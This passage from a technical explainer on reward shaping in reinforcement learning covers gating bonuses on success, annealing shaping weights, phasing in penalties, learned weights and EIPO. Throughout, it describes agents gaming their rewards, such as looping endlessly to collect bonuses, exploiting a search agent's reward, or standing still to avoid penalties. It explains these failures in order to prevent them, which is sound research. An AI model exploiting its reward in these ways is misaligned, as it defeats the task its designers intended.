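| Open a door and pick up an object | Opening doors, going to objects | Faster |
| A mixture of shorter instructions | Going to objects | No gain |
| Two instructions in a set order | Going to objects | Marginal gain |

The mixture showed no improvement because many of its instructions are barely harder than going to an object. The last task has over 1.5 million possible instructions, so the agent rarely saw the same one twice and the program's lists of relevant steps stayed unreliable.

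The results also depend on recognising completed steps correctly. The first network was trained on 15,000 examples. Training it on 2,000 gave equally good results, but with 100 it was right only 66% of the time and the agent learned poorly. The researchers varied the two networks and the size of the bonus but ran no version without the subtraction. The experiments therefore support rewarding relevant steps once, but only the proof supports the subtraction.

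### Paying only when the agent succeeds

Gating bonuses on success does the opposite of ELLA, because an episode keeps its bonuses only if it succeeds. The table compares undiscounted returns for a task with a reward of 10 for success and a single one-shot bonus of 3.

| Treatment of the bonus | Success with bonus | Success without bonus | Failure with bonus | Failure without bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
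| Plain one-shot bonus | 13 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| ELLA | 10 | 10 | 3 | 0 |
| Paid only on success | 13 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Flag as a potential | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

If the first two columns differ, a successful agent can still gain by making a detour. If the last two differ, an agent can learn from the returns of failed attempts. With the gate, detours can still pay off but failed attempts provide no guidance, which seems the worst combination. But the gate guarantees that no failed episode earns anything from the bonus, whatever its size and however many times the agent collects it, whereas ELLA's protection depends on a small λ and a cap.

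A gate is therefore most useful when the extra rewards describe how the agent should succeed, as they did for Verma's search agent. Before he added the gate, training collapsed around step 1,302, and it collapsed again after he doubled the maximum length of an attempt, so he blamed the structure of the reward. Changing the weights, he argues, would only have moved the exploit elsewhere. The factor he used as the gate is

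F₁ ÷ (1 + e^(−F₁)),

where F₁ measures the overlap between the agent's answer and the correct one, from 0 to 1. The factor is 0 with no overlap, 0.31 at an overlap of a half and 0.73 for a perfect answer.

The formula also gates the penalties among the extra terms, so an agent that gives a wrong answer with no overlap is not penalized for repeated searches or invalid commands, while an agent that answers correctly is. If a perfect answer's penalties exceeded its extra rewards by more than about 1.37, the agent would score lower for it than for a wrong answer. Verma recommends always penalizing web agents for invalid or repeated actions, which avoids penalizing only the agents that succeed.

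As with the form-filling agent, a strict gate leaves an agent early in training with nothing to learn from until it succeeds. Verma's training method compares several attempts at the same question and learns from the differences between their scores. If an agent succeeds on 1% of attempts and the method compares eight at a time, 92% of the groups contain no success. Every attempt in those groups scores zero, so the agent learns nothing from them, even if some came much closer than others. At a success rate of 50%, fewer than 1% of groups contain no success.

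Verma's smooth gate helps only if partly correct answers are common. If almost no answers overlap with the correct one, this gate stays closed too. For such tasks, he recommends training on worked examples first, giving partial credit for the task itself, or starting with easier questions.

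## Changing the weight of shaping during training

Caps and gates limit how much a bonus can earn, while annealing limits how long the agent trains on it. The designer multiplies the shaping term by a weight w that usually starts at 1 and falls to zero, so the total reward at any point in training is

R + wF.

By the end of training, the agent receives only the base reward, so an exploit that depended on the shaping reward F no longer produces any reward. But the agent has already spent much of its training on a different reward, and what it learned during that time affects whether it can still learn the task.

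### The weight at which finishing wins

In the earlier example, where finishing is worth about 6.1 and endless looping about 12.3, finishing becomes the better choice once the shaping weight w is below about 0.5. If w falls steadily from 1 to zero over two million steps, looping is the better choice for the first million.

This assumes that the agent reaches the goal whenever it tries. If its attempts succeed with probability q and otherwise earn nothing, trying has a higher expected reward than not trying only when w is below about 0.5q.

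| Success rate of attempts | Trying pays when w is below | Training step at which this happens |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.50 | 1.0 million |
| 50% | 0.25 | 1.5 million |
| 10% | 0.05 | 1.9 million |
| 1% | 0.005 | 1.99 million |

An agent that has had little practice at reaching the goal has a reason to try only when the schedule is almost over.

How far the weight must fall also depends on the discount factor. With γ = 0.999, the loop is worth 125 and the goal 9.5, so w has to fall below about 0.08. With γ = 1 and no time limit, the loop is worth more than the goal at every weight above zero. Repeatedly halving the weight would then never remove the exploit, because the weight would never reach zero.

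### Why the agent may keep looping

When w reaches zero, the agent receives reward only for reaching the goal, as in the original task. An agent that has settled into the loop no longer visits the goal, so its recent experience contains no reward to learn from. It also explores less than an untrained agent would.

Suppose the agent has four actions and picks one at random on 5% of steps. It then takes any particular unplanned action with a probability of 1.25%. The goal in the example is 50 steps away, but if the agent's policy leads back to the loop from every nearby cell, getting even five steps away takes five such actions in a row, which has a probability of about 3 in 10 billion.

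Algorithms such as PPO, which adjust action probabilities directly, have the same problem. After looping for a long time, the agent is almost certain to choose the loop's actions, and once every episode returns zero, the reward provides no signal for changing those probabilities. A designer can start some episodes near the goal so that the agent keeps receiving the base reward while the shaping weight falls.

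A time limit can also help. In the 200-step version of the example, an agent that can see the remaining time loops first and finishes late, so it reaches the goal in every episode even at full shaping weight. When the weight drops, it only has to learn to leave the loop earlier.

### Estimates and rewards left over from earlier weights

Bahrpeyma points out that changing the shaping term changes the values that an algorithm's estimates of future reward should match, so for a while the agent may pursue a bonus it no longer receives.

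The delay is longer when the algorithm stores past experience and trains on it again. Suppose w falls steadily from 1 to 0 over a million steps, and the algorithm keeps the last million steps with their original rewards. When w reaches zero, the stored bonuses still have an average weight of 0.5, so the loop looks about as good as the goal. If the algorithm keeps only the last 200,000 steps, the average is 0.1. Recalculating the stored rewards with the current weight avoids the problem, as it does when a potential changes.

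The agent's estimates for the goal can also deteriorate. If an agent that once learned the route to the goal stores a separate estimate for every state, it keeps its estimates for the route and can return to it when the estimate for the loop falls far enough. A neural network uses the same parameters for many states, so long training on the loop can overwrite what it had learned about the route.

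### Timing the withdrawal

Reducing the shaping weight too early takes away the agent's guidance before it can reach the goal reliably, but reducing it too late gives the agent more time to discover exploits and settle into them. The image-navigation agent began to exploit its angle reward only after about 300 million steps, so removing the reward by then might have prevented the problem.

A designer who doesn't know how fast the agent will learn can lower the weight as the agent's success rate rises. *WARL* (2026) does this with a physical aid instead of a reward. A simulated force helps two legged robots move and is withdrawn according to how often they succeed. Performance dropped as the force decreased but later recovered, and the robots spent most of the training time learning to manage without the force. A designer who anneals a bonus should therefore leave plenty of training time after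 the weight reaches zero.

A rule that lowers the shaping weight only when the agent succeeds fails if the agent is already exploiting the bonus. An agent in a loop never succeeds, so the weight never falls and the agent keeps collecting the bonus. The designer can set a deadline after which the weight falls anyway, or lower the weight whenever the total return rises but the base return doesn't.

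### Penalties that start low and rise

For penalties, designers often use the opposite schedule. They start with little or no penalty, let the agent learn to do the task clumsily, and then raise the penalty to its full size. If the full penalty P belongs to the base reward, this is annealing in another form, because

kP = P − (1 − k)P.

As k rises from 0 to 1, the agent receives a temporary refund of (1 − k)P that shrinks to nothing.

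Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots*, used a schedule of this kind to train ANYmal, a four-legged robot. They multiplied every penalty, but not the main objective, by a factor that rose to 1 during training. After learning in simulation, the physical robot ran at 1.5 metres per second, 25% faster than its previous record. In a test with changing speed commands, it used 78 watts of mechanical power, compared with 97 for the best earlier controller. Weak early penalties evidently didn't prevent it from learning to move efficiently. But the earlier controller had an entirely different design, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the schedule contributed.

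*Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains why penalties may need to be phased in during training. With elaborate penalties at full strength, the robot could learn to ignore the reward for following speed commands and stand still, which avoided several of the penalties. The remedy was to multiply all the penalties by a factor that rose linearly from 0 to 1.

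The break-even formula for learning traps shows how fast a penalty can safely rise. The table uses the earlier values of 10 for success and 1 for effort, with a full crash penalty of 50.

| Success rate | Largest penalty at which trying pays | Share of the full penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.9 | 6% |
| 50% | 8 | 16% |
| 70% | 20 | 40% |
| 80% | 35 | 70% |
| 90% | 80 | All of it |

Most of the increase in the penalty has to come after the agent is already good at the task. With a linear schedule, the penalty is 25 halfway through training, and an agent that succeeds on 60% of its attempts by then would get more reward by not attempting the task.

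*GeCCo* (2025), a system for legged robots, makes the penalties depend on what the robot can do. The robot has to touch the right points in a series of stages. Its training level goes up if it completes at least 10 stages in an episode and down if it completes fewer than five. Some penalties start with a weight of zero, which grows by 0.25 times the level. Higher levels also bring harder terrain and, after a certain point, an extra penalty for moving the feet too fast.

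The level can fall as well as rise, which gives the robot some protection against learning to do nothing. If it stops trying, it completes no stages, so its penalties shrink until trying earns more reward than doing nothing. But no schedule can correct a reward that, at full strength, favours doing nothing, as with the simulated pedestrians trained on energy use alone.

### Learning the weights from the base return

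Some methods adjust the weights automatically. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Utilize Shaping Rewards*, replace the single weight with a function z(s, a), which a neural network can represent, so that the same bonus can count for more in some situations than in others. The agent trains on

R(s, a) + z(s, a)F(s, a),

while the program adjusts z to raise the base return alone. Training alternates between two levels:

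1. The agent acts, and an ordinary algorithm improves its policy using the total reward with the current weights.
2. The improved policy acts, and the program estimates how much base reward its actions lead to.
3. The program works out how slightly different weights would have changed the policy, and moves the weights in the direction that would have increased the base return.

For example, suppose raising the weight of a bonus would have made the agent two percentage points more likely to loop, and looping lowers the base return by 6.1. The higher weight would have reduced the expected base return by about 0.12, so the program lowers the weight. If raising the weight from zero would still reduce the base return, the weight can become negative, which turns the bonus into a penalty.

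The third step is difficult because a policy results from many updates, each made with different weights. Hu and colleagues tried three approximations. The first gives the weights to the policy as an input, so the program can calculate directly how the policy responds to them. The second considers only the weights' effect on the latest update, and the third also carries forward their effects on earlier updates.

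The methods were tested on cartpole, where an agent moves a cart to keep a pole upright for up to 200 steps. The agent chose either from a few fixed forces or from a continuous range. The base reward is −1 when the pole falls and 0 otherwise. Each result is an average of 20 runs.

| Shaping term | Result |
|---|---|
| 0.1 for pushing in the direction that straightens the pole | With fixed forces, about 170 steps without shaping and almost 200 with it |
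| −0.1 for straightening the pole | With continuous forces, 130 to about 180 steps with learned weights, and poor results when simply added |
| Random values between −1 and 1 | Up to about 170 steps with learned weights, better than the alternatives |

The average weights started at 1. They rose to as much as 1.8 with the helpful term and became negative with the harmful one.

When the shaping term was helpful everywhere or harmful everywhere, a single learned weight worked better and faster than all three methods that give each situation its own weight. Those methods did best when the term was helpful if the pole leaned right and harmful if it leaned left.

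Hu and colleagues also trained simulated robots with a shaping term that rewarded weak joint forces, which can conflict with moving well. On the one-legged hopper, two of their methods first reduced the forces, then increased them again, and by the end performed far better than the alternatives.

In cartpole, even an untrained agent receives the base reward often, because it keeps dropping the pole. But an agent that has never reached a distant goal gets a base return of zero whatever it does, which gives no information about which way to move the weights. The method could therefore keep a competent agent from drifting into a loop, but it offers little help to an agent that found the loop before reaching the goal.

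Other researchers have since used a second learning program as a teacher. Bahrpeyma describes Reward Training Wheels, a 2025 system in which the teacher adjusts the weights of extra rewards to match the agent's current ability. The system reportedly did better than hand-designed rewards in simulated navigation and in off-road driving with a physical vehicle.

### Requiring that shaping doesn't lower the base return

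Chen, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Redeeming Intrinsic Rewards via Constrained Optimization*, treat the problem as a constraint. The agent should collect as much total reward as possible, but its base return must equal that of the best policy trained on the base reward alone. Their method, EIPO, enforces this with a Lagrange multiplier α, as in the earlier limits on penalized events. The agent trains on

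(1 + α)R + F,

so the shaping term has a weight of 1 ÷ (1 + α) relative to the base reward. In the looping example, finishing wins when α is above about 1.

Nobody knows the best possible base return in advance, so EIPO trains two policies. The mixed policy learns from both rewards, and the base-only policy learns from the base reward R alone.

1. The mixed policy acts, and the program uses its experience to improve the base-only policy.
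2. When the program's objective stops improving, the policies swap roles. The base-only policy acts, and its experience improves the mixed policy.
3. When that stops helping too, the program estimates the base return of both policies and changes α to α − β × (mixed base return − base-only base return), where β sets the size of the change.

If the mixed policy earns less base reward than the base-only policy, α rises and the shaping term gets less weight. This also addresses a weakness of annealing, because the base-only policy keeps optimizing the base reward while the mixed policy also optimizes the shaping bonus.

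Chen and colleagues tested EIPO with an exploration bonus called RND, which rewards the agent for observations that a network can't yet predict. In a small grid world, the goal was at the top. A corridor at the bottom contained dots that moved to new places each episode, so the agent could keep earning the bonus there. The corridor distracted agents trained on the plain sum of rewards. With EIPO, α fell for about the first half million steps, which gave the bonus more weight, and rose again after a million, once the agent had found the goal.

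The main experiment covered 61 Atari games, with at least five runs per game and method. Chen and colleagues measured the probability of improvement, which is roughly the chance that one method scores higher than another in a run of the same game. The plain bonus had a 0.49 probability of improvement over training on the base reward alone, so it helped about as often as it hurt. EIPO had a 0.65 probability of improvement over the same baseline.

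Ordinary linear annealing did better than the plain bonus, but EIPO's probability of improvement over annealing was 0.59. This may be because games need different schedules. In most games α rose over time, consistent with annealing, but in Carnival it fell near the end of training, and the score jumped.

The results were less decisive on games where the plain bonus beats the base reward alone. Scores are relative to agents trained on the base reward.

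| Method | Mean score | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Plain bonus | 385 | 86 to 757 |
| Bonus with the base reward rescaled | 427 | 87 to 852 |
| The same, with the bonus annealed | 384 | 84 to 753 |
| Two similar policies, without the constraint | 1.5 | 1.1 to 2.1 |
| EIPO | 436 | 109 to 875 |

The results here don't distinguish between four of the methods, but they clearly show that training two policies and keeping them similar isn't enough without the constraint.

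EIPO enforces its constraint only approximately, because it compares the mixed policy with the best base-only policy it has found so far. If neither policy has ever reached the goal, both have a base return of zero, and the constraint permits endless looping. EIPO also assumes that the two policies behave alike, so that each can learn from the other's experience, but a policy that loops behaves very differently from one that reaches the goal. EIPO's gains were less consistent with a second exploration bonus. Chen and colleagues suggest that the method might work for other kinds of shaping, but they tested only exploration bonuses.

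### Which changing rewards keep a guarantee

Annealing a non-potential bonus guarantees only that the final reward is the base reward. Potential-based shaping can do better, because the optimal policies can stay the same throughout training. But Bahrpeyma warns that multiplying a potential-based term by a changing weight doesn't preserve this property in general. The weight has to go inside the potential:

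F = γw_{k+1}Φ(s′) − w_kΦ(s),

where w_k is the weight when the agent leaves s and w_{k+1} is the weight when it arrives at s′.

For example, suppose γ = 0.99, a room has a potential of 10, and everywhere else has a potential of 0. The shaping weight falls from 1 to 0.9 just as the agent enters the room.

| Move | Weight outside the brackets | Weight inside the potential |
|---|---|---|
| Enter the room | 9.9 | 8.91 |
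| Leave on the next step | −9 | −9 |
| Discounted total | 0.99 | 0 |

When the weight multiplies the whole shaping term, the agent gains the bonus for entering a state at one weight and loses it on leaving at a lower one. It therefore keeps an extra (w_{k−1} − w_k)Φ(s) for each state it occupies while the weight is falling. This extra reward is negligible if the weight falls slowly. For example, if the weight falls from 1 to 0 over a million steps, the agent gains an extra 0.00001 per step in this room, or at most 0.001 in total. Changing the weight only between episodes removes the extra reward, because within each episode the term is ordinary potential-based shaping with the potential wΦ.

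| Scheme | What is proved |
|---|---|
| Non-potential bonus with a falling weight | Nothing about the policies learned along the way |
| Potential-based term with the weight inside | The optimal policies never change |
| Advice that affects only the choice of action and fades to zero | Under stated conditions, the agent converges to an optimal policy even if the advice is bad |
| Weights learned from the base return | No guarantee that the optimal policies stay the same |

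The third scheme, called Policy Invariant Explicit Shaping, also avoids outdated value estimates, since the advice never enters the reward.

The second guarantee has the same limits as ordinary potential-based shaping. It is also limited when the potential depends on the agent's own estimates or stored experience. The proof then applies to a larger problem that includes those quantities, and Bahrpeyma cautions against claiming the guarantee for the original task.

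Bahrpeyma counted 21 entries for methods that revise an added reward during training. None of them both chose its shaping by measured performance and preserved the optimal policies exactly. He presents this as a pattern in the methods he reviewed, so the two might still be combined. For example, a designer could use a program like Hu and colleagues' to set one weight for a potential-based term and hold it fixed during each episode. A poorly chosen weight could still slow learning, but it couldn't make an exploit optimal.
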